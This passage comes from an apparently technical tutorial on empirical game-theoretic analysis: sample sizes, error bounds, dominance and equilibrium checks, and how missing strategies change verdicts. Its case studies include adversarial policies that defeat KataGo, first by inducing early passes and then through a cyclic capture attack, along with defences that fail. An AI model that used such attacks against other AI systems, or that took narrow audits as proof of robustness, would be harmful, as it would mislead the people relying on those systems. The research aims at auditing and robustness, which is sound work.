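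Even the easy tests are easy only relative to the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. Wang and colleagues proved that deciding from noisy plays whether a particular action is rationalizable can, in the worst case, require a number of plays that also grows exponentially with the number of players, because the answer may depend on any combination of the opponents' actions.

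Even in a large table, an analyst can quickly prove that a dangerous strategy is strictly dominated, or find a belief under which it is a best response. An equilibrium that uses the strategy is also quick to verify once found. Showing that no equilibrium uses it may be infeasible, unless iterated strict dominance removes it. The hardness results concern the worst case, and moderately sized tables are often manageable in practice. Cheng and Wellman computed all the symmetric equilibria of most of their reduced games with Gambit, a software package for solving games. Gambit failed on a few for numerical reasons until they changed the payoffs slightly.

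## How many simulated games does a reliable verdict need?

The dominance and best-response programs compute exact answers from their input payoffs. In an empirical game, each payoff is an average over a limited number of episodes (simulator runs), and a modest error in one average can reverse the verdict.

On the narrow road, Left and Right each earn 1 against Force, while Force earns 0.5 against itself. Suppose an analyst runs ten episodes of each pairing and gets averages of 0.8 for Left against Force, 0.8 for Right against Force and 0.9 for Force against itself, with the rest of the table correct. Force now seems to earn 0.1 more than any mixture of Left and Right when the other car plays Force, so its estimated dominance margin is −0.1 instead of 0.5. A solver could then report an equilibrium in which both cars use Force. Mistaking an undominated policy for a dominated one matters more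 for safety. If Force really earned 1.1 against itself, it would be undominated, but an average of 0.9 could make it look like a policy that no self-interested driver would choose.

### How much error a verdict can absorb

Suppose that every estimated payoff lies within $\epsilon$ of its true value. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, call such a table a uniform $\epsilon$-approximation. Mixing strategies can't make the error larger, because a mixture's payoff is a weighted average of table entries and its error is the same weighted average of theirs. But a mixture's lead over the suspect strategy $d$ is a difference between two payoffs. In the worst case one is too high by $\epsilon$ and the other too low by $\epsilon$, so the lead is off by $2\epsilon$. This limit holds for every mixture and every opponent choice, so it also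 holds for the dominance margin $M$ and its estimate $\hat M$:

$$|\hat M - M| \le 2\epsilon.$$

An estimated margin above $2\epsilon$ therefore establishes that $d$ is strictly dominated in the restricted game. An estimate below $-2\epsilon$ rules out both strict and weak dominance, since a weakly dominated strategy never has a negative margin. An estimate between these thresholds leaves the question undecided. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues use the same $2\epsilon$ threshold to decide when an algorithm may safely discard a strategy.

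An analyst who wants to be sure of reaching a decision before running any simulations needs more accuracy than this. The estimated margin may be $2\epsilon$ too low, so only a true margin above $4\epsilon$ is certain to give an estimate above the $2\epsilon$ threshold. Force's true margin is 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the threshold is also 0.5, so whether the estimate exceeds it depends on chance. With $\epsilon$ just under 0.125, the estimate is sure to exceed it.

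Sampling cannot settle an exact tie, however many games are simulated. In the variant of the road where Force earns 1 against itself, its margin is exactly zero, so the estimate always stays in the undecided band. After a million episodes per pairing, the analyst would know only that the margin is within a few hundredths of zero, so Force could still be strictly dominated or not dominated at all. Every strategy that is weakly but not strictly dominated has a margin of exactly zero, so simulation alone can never establish weak dominance. The analyst needs another way to establish the tie, such as a proof from the simulator's code that two policies earn the same in a certain situation.

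A similar argument covers equilibria. Tuyls and colleagues proved that an equilibrium of the estimated game has a regret of at most $2\epsilon$ in the true one. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues extended this to all equilibria, in both directions. If $E_\gamma$ denotes the set of profiles with regret up to $\gamma$, then

$$E_0(\Gamma_{\downarrow X}) \subseteq E_{2\epsilon}(\hat\Gamma) \subseteq E_{4\epsilon}(\Gamma_{\downarrow X}).$$

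By the first inclusion, every true equilibrium is among the profiles whose estimated regret is at most $2\epsilon$. An auditor who wants to rule Force out of every equilibrium has to search that whole set, because the exact equilibria of the estimated table may leave out some true ones. By the second inclusion, the set may also contain profiles that are only close to equilibrium. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, it would contain the profile in which both cars play Force, whose regret is 0.5, even if every estimate were perfect.

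### From payoff error to a number of episodes

Hoeffding's inequality links $\epsilon$ to the number of episodes. If the score of a single episode always falls in a range of width $c$, the average of $m$ independent episodes misses the true mean by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2/c^2}$. A table has many payoffs, though, and the verdict needs all of them to be accurate at once. With $K$ payoffs and a total failure probability of $\delta$, the analyst allows each payoff a failure probability of $\delta/K$, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. Solving for $m$ gives

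$$m \ge \frac{c^2 \ln(2K/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

Say that scores on the road run from 0 to 5, so $c = 5$. The table has nine payoffs. For a 5% failure probability and $\epsilon = 0.25$,

$$m \ge \frac{25 \times \ln(360)}{2 \times 0.0625} \approx 1{,}177.2,$$

or 1,178 episodes per pairing. There are only six pairings to run, because an episode of Left against Force yields a score for each of them. The table below repeats the calculation for twenty policies and for half the error.

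| Policies | Payoffs | $\epsilon$ | Episodes per pairing | Pairings | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.25 | 1,178 | 6 | 7,068 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.125 | 4,709 | 6 | 28,254 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.25 | 1,937 | 210 | 406,770 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.125 | 7,745 | 210 | 1,626,450 |

Correcting for many payoffs adds relatively few episodes per pairing, because $K$ enters only through a logarithm. Going from three policies to twenty raises the number of episodes per pairing by about two thirds, and most of the increase in the total comes from having 35 times as many pairings. Extra confidence also takes relatively few additional episodes. Cutting the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% in the three-policy case raises the number per pairing from 1,178 to 1,960. Greater accuracy has a larger effect, because detecting a margin half as large requires half the error, which quadruples the number of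 episodes.

Tuyls and colleagues applied a bound of this kind to real data. Each pair of three AlphaGo versions had played between 63 and 133 games, with payoffs measured as win rates. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, the bound gave a probability of at least 0.78 that the version that won in the estimated game was a $2\epsilon$-equilibrium of the true one. Even if it was, a player could still have gained up to 30 percentage points by switching versions, and there was up to a 22% chance that it wasn't. For a three-by-three table from Leduc poker, a miniature poker game with payoffs between −13 and 13, they had 100 samples per cell but would have needed 886,000 to bound the error by 0.05 with 95% confidence.

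Their formula assumes that the payoffs are independent of one another, which Areyan Viqueria and colleagues consider needlessly strong. They give the example of a simulator that draws the weather first, where snow raises every agent's score at once. The Bonferroni correction still works in that case, as long as the episodes are independent.

When a policy is dangerous, the analyst should choose the range $c$ as carefully as the sample size. Suppose that in each episode Force had a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing and losing 1,000 points. This would lower its average by about 1 point, twice its margin, but about 90% of 100-episode samples would contain no crash. Widening the range to include the crash would raise the number of episodes required per pairing from 1,178 to about 48 million.

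### Using what the data show about the noise

Hoeffding's bound assumes the worst about how scores spread within their range. Bennett's inequality takes the variance into account. With $v$ as the largest variance of any payoff in the table, Wellman and colleagues give the requirement as

$$m \ge 2 \ln\frac{2K}{\delta}\left(\frac{c}{3\epsilon} + \frac{v}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

If no score on the road has a variance above 0.5, the analyst needs 173 episodes per pairing with this inequality instead of 1,178. If the variance is 6.25, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 5, the analyst needs 1,256, only 78 more than without it. The survey's simulations of four bidding games show the same pattern. In practice the analyst has to estimate the variance from the same episodes, and "empirical" versions of the inequality add an allowance for error in that estimate.

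*Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)* (2025) uses such a bound in a training algorithm that never fills in a payoff table. It draws opponents at random from a mixed strategy and averages each policy's scores against them, so it needs one estimate per policy instead of one per pairing. These averages are enough to judge whether Force is a best response to the mixture, but not whether it is dominated, because Force could have a low average and still do well against one opponent.

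Wellman and colleagues tested how these error allowances affect the search for equilibria, using 100 random auction games with three bidders, four goods and three bidding strategies. They checked each of the 27 pure profiles in every game after 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 samples per profile, and counted a profile as an equilibrium if its estimated regret fell below a threshold based on the empirical Bennett bound. They treated estimates from 10,000 samples as the truth. At 100 samples the method returned many spurious equilibria, which were not equilibria of the true game, and these steadily disappeared as the samples increased. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues saw the same decline in a five-player congestion game, where players choose among facilities that become less rewarding as more people use them. The true equilibrium was on the list at every sample size. An early list is therefore more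 reliable for ruling out a dangerous profile than for confirming one, so finding one on the list is a reason to run more episodes.

Another way to economise is to remove some of the noise. Wellman and colleagues describe a supply-chain game from the Trading Agent Competition in which one sample took seven hours of computing time, and much of the variation came from how much consumers happened to buy. Analysts can correct for that kind of luck with a control variate, a quantity that moves with the payoff and whose true average $\mu$ they know:

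$$\hat u_{\text{adj}} = \hat u - \beta(\bar z - \mu).$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average demand in the simulated episodes, and $\beta$ is how much an extra unit of demand adds to the payoff. If demand happened to be unusually strong in a strategy's episodes, the formula lowers that strategy's average payoff to compensate. In the supply-chain study, this adjustment cut the amount of simulation needed by up to half.

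### The bootstrap

Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of scores often greatly overstate the likely error in a particular payoff table. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with an auction that has two bidders, two items and two strategies, which is small enough to solve exactly. They simulated each profile only 20 times. The Bennett bound allowed a payoff error of up to 5.63, and therefore a regret of more than 11, but the estimated game's only symmetric equilibrium had a regret of 0.01 in the true game.

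The bootstrap is a way to estimate the likely error from the samples themselves. For each cell, the analyst draws 20 scores with replacement from the 20 observed, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst averages each cell's draws to make a new table, then calculates the regret of the original equilibrium in that table. Fifty such tables gave a median regret of 0.16, and 95% of them gave 0.72 or less. Solving the linear program once per table could also give a range for a dominance margin, although the published tests concern regret.

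In *Scaling Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Cassell (2014) tested using the method to decide when to stop sampling. He added samples until a bootstrap interval for a profile's regret lay entirely above or below a chosen threshold. Across synthetic games and a simulated credit network, this rule classified at least 92% of candidate profiles correctly in every setting.

The rule did badly in one of those settings, which the overall figure doesn't show. With the strictest threshold on the raw credit-network data, 96 of 1,000 candidates were approximate equilibria. The rule reached a confident verdict on 12 of these and rejected all 12. Its accuracy over the 1,000 candidates was still 97%, because most candidates were not equilibria and it was right about those. An auditor relying on the rule to find a dangerous equilibrium would have missed it. In a second experiment, upper bounds meant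 to cover the true regret 95% of the time covered it only about 90% of the time when sampling stopped after five observations per profile.

Areyan Viqueria and colleagues add that the bootstrap can be too optimistic when scores are skewed or contain outliers, and they advise against it when an application needs high certainty. The rare crash on the road is such a case, because if the crash isn't among the observed episodes, it won't appear in any resampled table.

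Their own bounds are loose in a different way. When they shrank the computed error by more than a third in tests on random games, the guarantee still held as often as promised. It makes sense to use the bootstrap to decide where more simulation is worthwhile, and a worst-case bound for the final claim that a dangerous strategy is dominated.

### Dropping profiles that are already settled

Running every pairing equally often wastes episodes on easy comparisons. In the road example, the coin toss scores 1 more than Force against Left and against Right, but only 0.5 more against Force, so the payoffs against Force need the most accurate estimates.

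Progressive sampling with pruning, which Areyan Viqueria and colleagues introduced, applies this idea in rounds. The algorithm simulates every profile 100 times, computes the error bound, and discards profiles that can no longer be equilibria. It then doubles the number of samples for the rest and repeats. When the aim is to find mixed equilibria, it discards only strategies that the $2\epsilon$ threshold shows to be dominated. A later version by Cousins and co-authors also stops sampling payoffs once their estimates are accurate enough, starting with the least noisy ones.

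The allowed failure probability has to be split across the rounds of testing. An analyst who tests at 5% after every round and stops at the first convincing result will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each test is another chance to get a misleading result by luck.

In experiments with 200 random games of each size, pruning gave smaller errors than uniform sampling for the same number of samples when the table had 324 or 1,024 payoffs. With 8 or 24 payoffs there was little to prune, and uniform sampling could do slightly better. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) found that at the small budgets they studied, progressive sampling could not discard any profiles and so offered no guarantee.

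### Noise over several rounds of elimination

Iterated elimination is more fragile than a single dominance test because each round depends on the earlier ones. If payoffs from single simulations of the three-bidder auction span 100 points, Hoeffding's bound for its 10,000 simulations per profile gives an $\epsilon$ of about 1.8, so a margin has to exceed 3.6 to be reliable. The margin of 7.9 for bidding 0.7 is large enough, but the later margin of 0.1 for bidding 0.5 is far too small. To be sure of confirming a margin that small, an analyst would need more than 50 million simulations per profile.

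Wang and colleagues worked out how the number of samples needed grows when each of $N$ players has $A$ actions. They treat an action as clearly eliminated if its margin is at least $\Delta$ in some round, and accept either answer for smaller margins. The direct method, sampling every profile and running the elimination on the estimated table with a tolerance of $\Delta/2$, takes $N A^N / \Delta^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. No method can do much better in the worst case, because deciding whether even one given action survives requires on the order of $A^{N-1}/\Delta^2$ samples. With ten players and ten actions each, $A^{N-1}$ is a billion.

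Finding *some* profile that survives elimination takes far fewer samples, roughly $LNA/\Delta^2$, where $L$ is the number of elimination rounds. Each player starts with any action and repeatedly switches to the best response to the others' previous choices, as estimated by simulation. A best response to actions that survive $l$ rounds must survive at least $l + 1$, so after $L$ steps the players use only surviving actions. In the auction, three bidders who start at 0.7 would move to 0.5 and then to 0.3. This is a good way to find reasonable behaviour, but it does not determine whether a particular dangerous strategy survives, which requires many more samples.

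Noise slows the agents' learning as well as the analysis, which matters because later rounds of elimination assume that trained agents drop dominated actions. In *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, Wu, Xu and Yao (2022) study learners that see only a noisy payoff for the action they just played. They show that a broad class of standard algorithms takes exponentially many rounds of play to drop every iteratively dominated action in some games. An action may have earned well while opponents were still playing badly, and algorithms that weigh their whole history keep crediting it after the opponents have changed. Wu and colleagues designed an algorithm that gradually discounts old rewards, and proved that it needs only polynomially many rounds of play. A dangerous policy that the analysis removes in a later round of elimination may therefore still be in use when training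 ends.

### Tables with many players

With two players, twenty policies make a manageable table, but the table grows quickly as players are added. Cassell gives the example of a market with 100 participants and three strategies each, which has $3^{100}$ profiles, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

If the participants are interchangeable, counting how many use each strategy cuts the number of strategy combinations to 5,151. The payoffs are usually stored in a heuristic payoff table, a compact format that Walsh and his IBM colleagues introduced. In the auction, the row for two bidders at 0.3 and one at 0.5 contains the payoffs 44.7 and 44.2, with a blank for 0.7. Wellman and colleagues explain that the format also handles games with several roles, such as buyers and sellers, if the players within each role are interchangeable.

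Twenty policies with five interchangeable cars make 42,504 profiles, and with ten cars they make about 20 million. At that size, the analyst has to leave some profiles in the table unsimulated.

Confirming an equilibrium requires payoffs only for the profile itself and the deviations from it, so a partly filled payoff table can be enough. Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games*, proposed a search method that tracks the largest gain from deviating found so far for each profile. It repeatedly simulates another deviation from the profile where that gain is smallest, until that profile has no untested deviations left. The method assumes exact payoffs. In random five-player games with ten strategies per player and at least one pure equilibrium, it confirmed one after examining 37% of the profiles on average. In congestion games, whose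 structure makes equilibria easy to reach, 0.15% was enough.

For two players, Wellman and colleagues describe a shortcut that requires even less simulation. It starts with any policy for player 1, finds player 2's best response, and then finds player 1's best response to that. If player 1 plays each of its two policies half the time and player 2 plays its best response to the first, the profile's regret is at most half the payoff range. With twenty policies, this takes 39 of the 400 pairings. But in the road example, half the payoff range is 2.5 points, five times the regret when both cars play Force.

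Analysts can also predict missing payoffs from known ones. In the survey's auction, averaging the payoffs for bidding 0.3 and 0.5 against two rivals at 0.3 predicts a payoff of 47.85 for bidding 0.4, but simulation gives 50.48. Simulating more episodes of the known profiles would not remove that error, because it comes from assuming that payoffs change in a straight line. Lanier and colleagues predict missing payoffs with a learned model to save simulations as training adds new policies to a table. They prove that a payoff error affects a player's regret at an estimated equilibrium only in proportion to how often the opponent plays the strategy concerned. At the road equilibrium where both cars keep left, only the three payoffs against Left matter. On their synthetic games, this made the error bounds four to six times tighter than the standard one.

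Establishing dominance allows no such shortcut, because dominance has to hold against every opponent choice, however rarely opponents make it. A missing or badly predicted entry for Force against Force therefore leaves the verdict undecided. Refuting dominance can take far fewer entries. In the variant where Force earns 3 against Left and against Right, those two columns are enough to refute it.

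A more drastic step is player reduction, which replaces a game with many interchangeable players by one with a few. If nine bidders are reduced to three by hierarchical reduction, each player stands for three real bidders. A change of strategy then moves three bidders at once, which gives the wrong value for what one bidder could gain by switching alone. Deviation-preserving reduction avoids this by having the player whose payoff is being calculated stand for one real bidder, while the other two stand for four each. With three strategies, the analyst simulates 18 of the 55 profiles. Reducing 101 bidders to three players would still require only 18 profiles, out of 5,253.

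A profile in which everyone plays the same pure strategy is an equilibrium of this reduced game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the original. Other results can be arbitrarily wrong in the worst case, though the method has worked reasonably well in practice. Wellman and colleagues cite Brinkman, who reduced financial markets of up to 216 traders to four or six players and found that the added regret was small relative to the variability of the models.

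A strategy that is undominated under deviation-preserving reduction is also undominated in the original game, because every combination of opponents' strategies in the reduced game is also possible in the original. But a strategy that is dominated in the reduced game may not be dominated in the original, which includes combinations the reduction leaves out. In the nine-bidder example, the number of opponents who use any given strategy in the reduced game is always zero, four or eight. A dangerous bidding pact that pays only when exactly one other bidder joins could look strictly dominated, because the analyst would never have simulated the case in which it works.

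## What can strategies missing from the table change?

Even if every payoff in the table is exact, a conclusion about dominance can be wrong for the full game, because the table leaves policies out. The kind of mistake depends on which player's policies are missing.

Write $X_i$ for the policies that the table gives the player under test, and $X_{-i}$ for the choices it gives the opponents. The dominance margin of a strategy $d$ is then

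$$M(d) = \max_{x \in \Delta(X_i \setminus \{d\})} \; \min_{s_{-i} \in X_{-i}} \big[ u_i(x, s_{-i}) - u_i(d, s_{-i}) \big].$$

Adding a policy for the player enlarges the set over which the maximum runs, so the margin rises or stays the same. A missing alternative can therefore dominate a strategy that nothing in the table dominates, but it can't make a dominated strategy undominated. Adding a policy for the opponents enlarges the set over which the minimum runs, so the margin falls or stays the same. This means a strategy that looks dominated in the table may not be once the missing opponent policy is included, while an undominated strategy will stay undominated.

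| Verdict in the table | Can a missing opponent policy overturn it? | Can a missing alternative for the player overturn it? |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy is strictly dominated | Yes | No |
| The strategy is not strictly dominated | No | Yes |
| It is a best response to a given mixture of opponents | No | Yes |
| It is not a best response to that mixture | No | No |
| A given profile is an equilibrium | Yes | Yes |
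| A given profile is not an equilibrium | No | No |
| Some equilibrium uses the strategy, or none does | Yes | Yes |

The best-response rows concern payoffs against one fixed mixture of opponent policies. Adding a new opponent policy does not change those payoffs, but it may make the mixture a poor prediction of the opponents the player will face.

Missing strategies can change equilibrium verdicts more easily because an equilibrium requires that no player would gain by switching. If a policy is missing from the opponents' side, one of the opponents may prefer it to its current choice. The last row is the least obvious, since a new option for the player can bring one of its *old* options into equilibrium. Suppose that in the door game the intruder's payoff for staying out is 1 instead of 2, and the intruder can attack only door 1. A guard who expects any attack stands at door 1, so no equilibrium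 includes an attack. If the intruder can also attack door 2, the guard can't cover both. In the only equilibrium, the intruder attacks each door half the time and gets an average payoff of 1.5, which is more than it would get by staying out.

Adding strategies to the table can raise a fixed profile's regret but can't lower it, because regret is the largest gain a player can get by deviating to a strategy in the table. The computed regret is therefore a lower bound on the regret in the full game. An upper bound requires other information, such as a limit on payoffs. For example, if two cars that both keep left earn 4 each and no car can ever earn more than 5, neither car can gain more than 1 by switching to a missing policy.

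An equilibrium of the table always has zero regret within the table, however poorly the table covers the full game. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead measure coverage by population exploitability. This is the smallest average gain from deviating to any strategy in the full game, over all mixtures of the policies in the table. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a table with only Rock has a population exploitability of 1. Adding Paper lowers it to 1/3, and adding Scissors lowers it to 0. Computing the measure requires best responses from outside the table, which the analyst lacks. Payoffs inside the table can also be a poor guide to what to add. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any rule that uses only those payoffs to choose the mixture to train against, there is a game in which the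 search never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy.

### Both mistakes on the narrow road

Suppose the car under test comes from a country where everyone keeps left, and nobody has trained a Right policy for it. It can use only Left or Force, while the other car can also use Right.

| Tested car | against Left | against Right | against Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0 | 1 |
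| Force | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Force is undominated here because it earns more than Left against Right, and its margin is −1. The game also has an equilibrium in which the tested car uses Force and the other car uses Right. The tested car would drop from 1 to 0 by switching to Left, and the other car can't earn more than its current 1 by switching. An auditor with this table would report that self-interest can sustain the dangerous policy.

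Adding Right to the tested car's options reverses the results. The coin toss between Left and Right now dominates Force, again by a margin of 0.5. The profile that had looked like an equilibrium no longer is one, because the tested car could now earn 4 against Right, which raises the profile's regret from 0 to 3.

Both cars now get a fourth policy, Yield, which stops at the last wide spot and waits for the other car to pass. If both cars use it, they wait for each other and earn nothing.

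| Row policy | against Left | against Right | against Force | against Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Force | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Yield | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Force is undominated again, since it is the best response to Yield. Force against Yield is also a strict equilibrium, because the car using Force would lose at least 1 by switching and the car using Yield would lose at least 0.5. No equilibrium in the smaller table used Force. The three earlier equilibria are still equilibria in the larger table, so it doesn't imply that cars will use Force.

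Yield has opposite effects when added to the two sides of the table. If only the tested car could use it, the margin by which Force is dominated would double from 0.5 to 1, because Yield earns exactly 1 more than Force against Left, Right and Force. Once the other car can use Yield too, the margin falls to −1.

If the other car yields with probability $y$ and otherwise tosses a coin between Left and Right, Force earns $1 + 2y$, the coin toss earns 2 and Yield earns $2 - 2y$. Force is therefore the best choice only when more than half the traffic yields. A manufacturer that fills the road with cautious cars may create an incentive for someone else to build an aggressive one, and a table drawn up before the cautious cars existed would not show that incentive.

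The missing opponent matters less in the survey's auction. Bidding 0.5 is dominated only if the table leaves out rivals who bid 0.7, and a self-interested rival has no reason to bid 0.7 because that bid is itself dominated. Omitting Yield is more serious. Yield is the best response to Force, so anyone who trained a car against Force could find it.

### A losing reply to a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes a match in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with the help of a two-stone handicap. He said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently even with the handicap. In a table of ordinary opponents, KataGo would look close to unbeatable.

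Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a policy solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network but not inspect the weights. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers blocked that with a hard-coded rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games, and they trained a second. This "cyclic" adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

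KataGo searches ahead before each move, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits to positions. At 4,096 visits, which Wang and colleagues judge much stronger than the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

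Two copies of KataGo each win half their games against each other. If no other strategy in the table beats KataGo more than half the time, both sides playing KataGo is an equilibrium with zero regret. Adding the cyclic adversary raises that regret to at least 47 percentage points at 4,096 visits. This is a lower bound because the best reply to KataGo may do better than the trained adversary.

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats human amateurs, but the adversary plays Go badly and loses to those amateurs. If KataGo were left out of the opponents' columns, the adversary would look dominated, since an amateur does better against both other amateurs and the adversary. With KataGo included, the adversary is the best reply to the strongest player in the table. Czarnecki and co-authors argued in 2020 that cycles like this fade in real games as players get stronger, which would make missing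 strategies less of a concern among experts. Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence that large cycles remain even at KataGo's level.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. That network would have passed an audit against known attacks. After more training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

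Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on attack positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer, to see whether the convolutional design caused the vulnerability. All three remained vulnerable to newly trained attacks.

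| Program attacked | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

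The defences did make attacks harder. The attack that had won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the same research. The separately trained attack on the nine-round defender used less than 5% of the defender's training compute, but it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, but finding new attacks over the nine rounds took 18 times as much as the defence.

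The nine rounds also show how a failed search for a winning reply can mislead. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the defenders they trained on, which made those defenders look robust. But the attacker from the last round beat all of those defenders, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. An analyst who reports that no winning reply exists has usually shown only that one search with one budget didn't find one, so the report should state the budget.

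KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions fixes for blind spots continuing through 2025. It also warns that one small network, apparently optimised for beating superhuman opponents, "might be fragile" in unfamiliar situations. KataGo has since released transformer networks, which AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* says misread complicated fights less often. The attacks in the table predate those networks, but the 78% result against a different transformer is a reason not to assume that the new design removes the vulnerability.

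### What "zero" means against a fixed pool

The Go researchers trained new opponents for each program they tested. A cheaper approach is to write a few opponents by hand and measure how well they do. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* builds this into the training of language models, with a penalty whenever scripted adversaries profit at the model's expense. For a model's policy $\pi$ and a pool of adversaries $\mathcal{E}$, the measure is

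$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{o \in \mathcal{E}} \big[ u(o, \pi) - u_{\text{fair}} \big],$$

where $u(o, \pi)$ is what adversary $o$ earns against the model and $u_{\text{fair}}$ is a benchmark for play without an attacker. Worst-case exploitability would take the maximum over every policy an opponent could use. This measure takes an average over a few of them, and an average can't exceed the maximum.

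The paper's best-known result comes from Kuhn Poker, a game with three cards, a one-chip ante and at most one bet of one chip. Both models tested, Gemma 4 E4B-it and Qwen 3.5-4B, had zero measured exploitation. The pool contained two adversaries, one that plays close to the equilibrium strategy and one that always bets, so the result means only that these two gained no measured advantage. The method section distinguishes this from exploitability by any opponent, but the conclusion calls the result "zero exploitability".

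A policy can do well against both adversaries and still have a weakness. For example, a player who moves second might follow the equilibrium strategy, except that it always calls a bet when holding the Queen, the middle card, instead of calling only some of the time. Against an exact equilibrium opponent, this change doesn't affect the player's average winnings, because that opponent bluffs just often enough to make calling and folding equally good. Against the opponent who always bets, the player wins a third of a chip per hand on average. But an opponent missing from the pool, who bets with the King and never bluffs, gains a ninth of a chip per hand more than it could against equilibrium play.

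Kuhn Poker has only twelve decision points, so if a model's strategy doesn't change from hand to hand, an analyst could estimate how it plays at each one and compute the exact best response. In most games, the analyst can only test the model against the strategies in the pool, and has to argue that they cover the ways an opponent might attack.

### What counts as one strategy, and whose payoff counts

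Qwen's measured exploitation in Kuhn Poker also changed during training. It was 0 at step 75 and 0.847 at the final checkpoint, higher than the untrained model's 0.705. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, and these two behave differently enough to need separate rows. Wellman and colleagues show a chess table whose 56 strategies are all checkpoints of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Such a table covers one training process in detail but gives no information about policies that a different process would produce.

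An agent's weights alone don't determine its strategy. KataGo at 4,096 visits and KataGo at 10 million visits are different strategies, with different losing rates against the same adversary. A language model's strategy also depends on the prompt, the sampling temperature and the software that turns its text into moves. In the experiments with the SEPO method, 3% to 9% of rounds produced no readable action, and a fallback procedure then chose the model's most likely legal move. That fallback is part of the strategy in the table, so the same model deployed without it would be a different strategy.

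Some analysts merge a whole category of strategies into one row, as Leibo and colleagues did with cooperative and defecting policies. This can hide the same things as leaving a strategy out. In the earlier example, the tested car has only Left and Force. If we merge the other car's Left and Right into one category, "follows a convention", with equal weights, Left averages 2 against the category and Force averages 1, so Left dominates Force. In the unmerged table, Force was undominated because it does better than Left against Right. Merging replaces the two opposing strategies with a fixed average, so the table can no longer represent the belief that the other car will probably keep right.

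A strategy can also include a rule for adapting. One of the games in the SEPO experiments is an eight-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each per round, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. In a single round, defecting dominates cooperating. This changes when each strategy is a rule for playing all eight rounds. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, earns 24 against itself. Always defecting earns only 12 against tit-for-tat, so it no longer dominates. In a table with just these two rules, both players using tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. But tit-for-tat with a defection in the last round earns 26 against tit-for-tat, so adding this third rule to the table means that both players using tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium.

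The analyst also has to decide whose payoff goes in the cells. To predict what training or competition will favour, the cells should contain the agent's actual reward. To judge harm, the analyst needs the effect on others, such as the people walking on the verge. Mixing the two can produce a reassuring result that doesn't predict what agents will do. If the analyst subtracts 2 from every Force payoff to represent the danger to pedestrians, Force gets only 1 against Yield, and the coin toss dominates it again. The car's incentives haven't changed, because it doesn't actually lose the 2 points. A real fine of more than 1 point per use would change them. The SEPO objective includes separate penalties for collusion and for harm to outsiders, since two agents in a stable cartel may each be doing the best they can for themselves. Those penalties change the agents' incentives because they apply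 during training. Adding them afterwards to a table of a model's ordinary payoffs would only evaluate its conduct.

Finally, the simulator limits which policies anyone could add. If simulated cars have no horn, further training cannot produce a policy that negotiates by honking. The simulator's rules also determine who wins. KataGo lost games by passing early under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computer Go that gave it no credit for territory still containing the adversary's stray stones. An analyst whose simulator scored those stones as captured would have recorded the same games as wins for KataGo.

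## How do policy-space response oracles find missing strategies?

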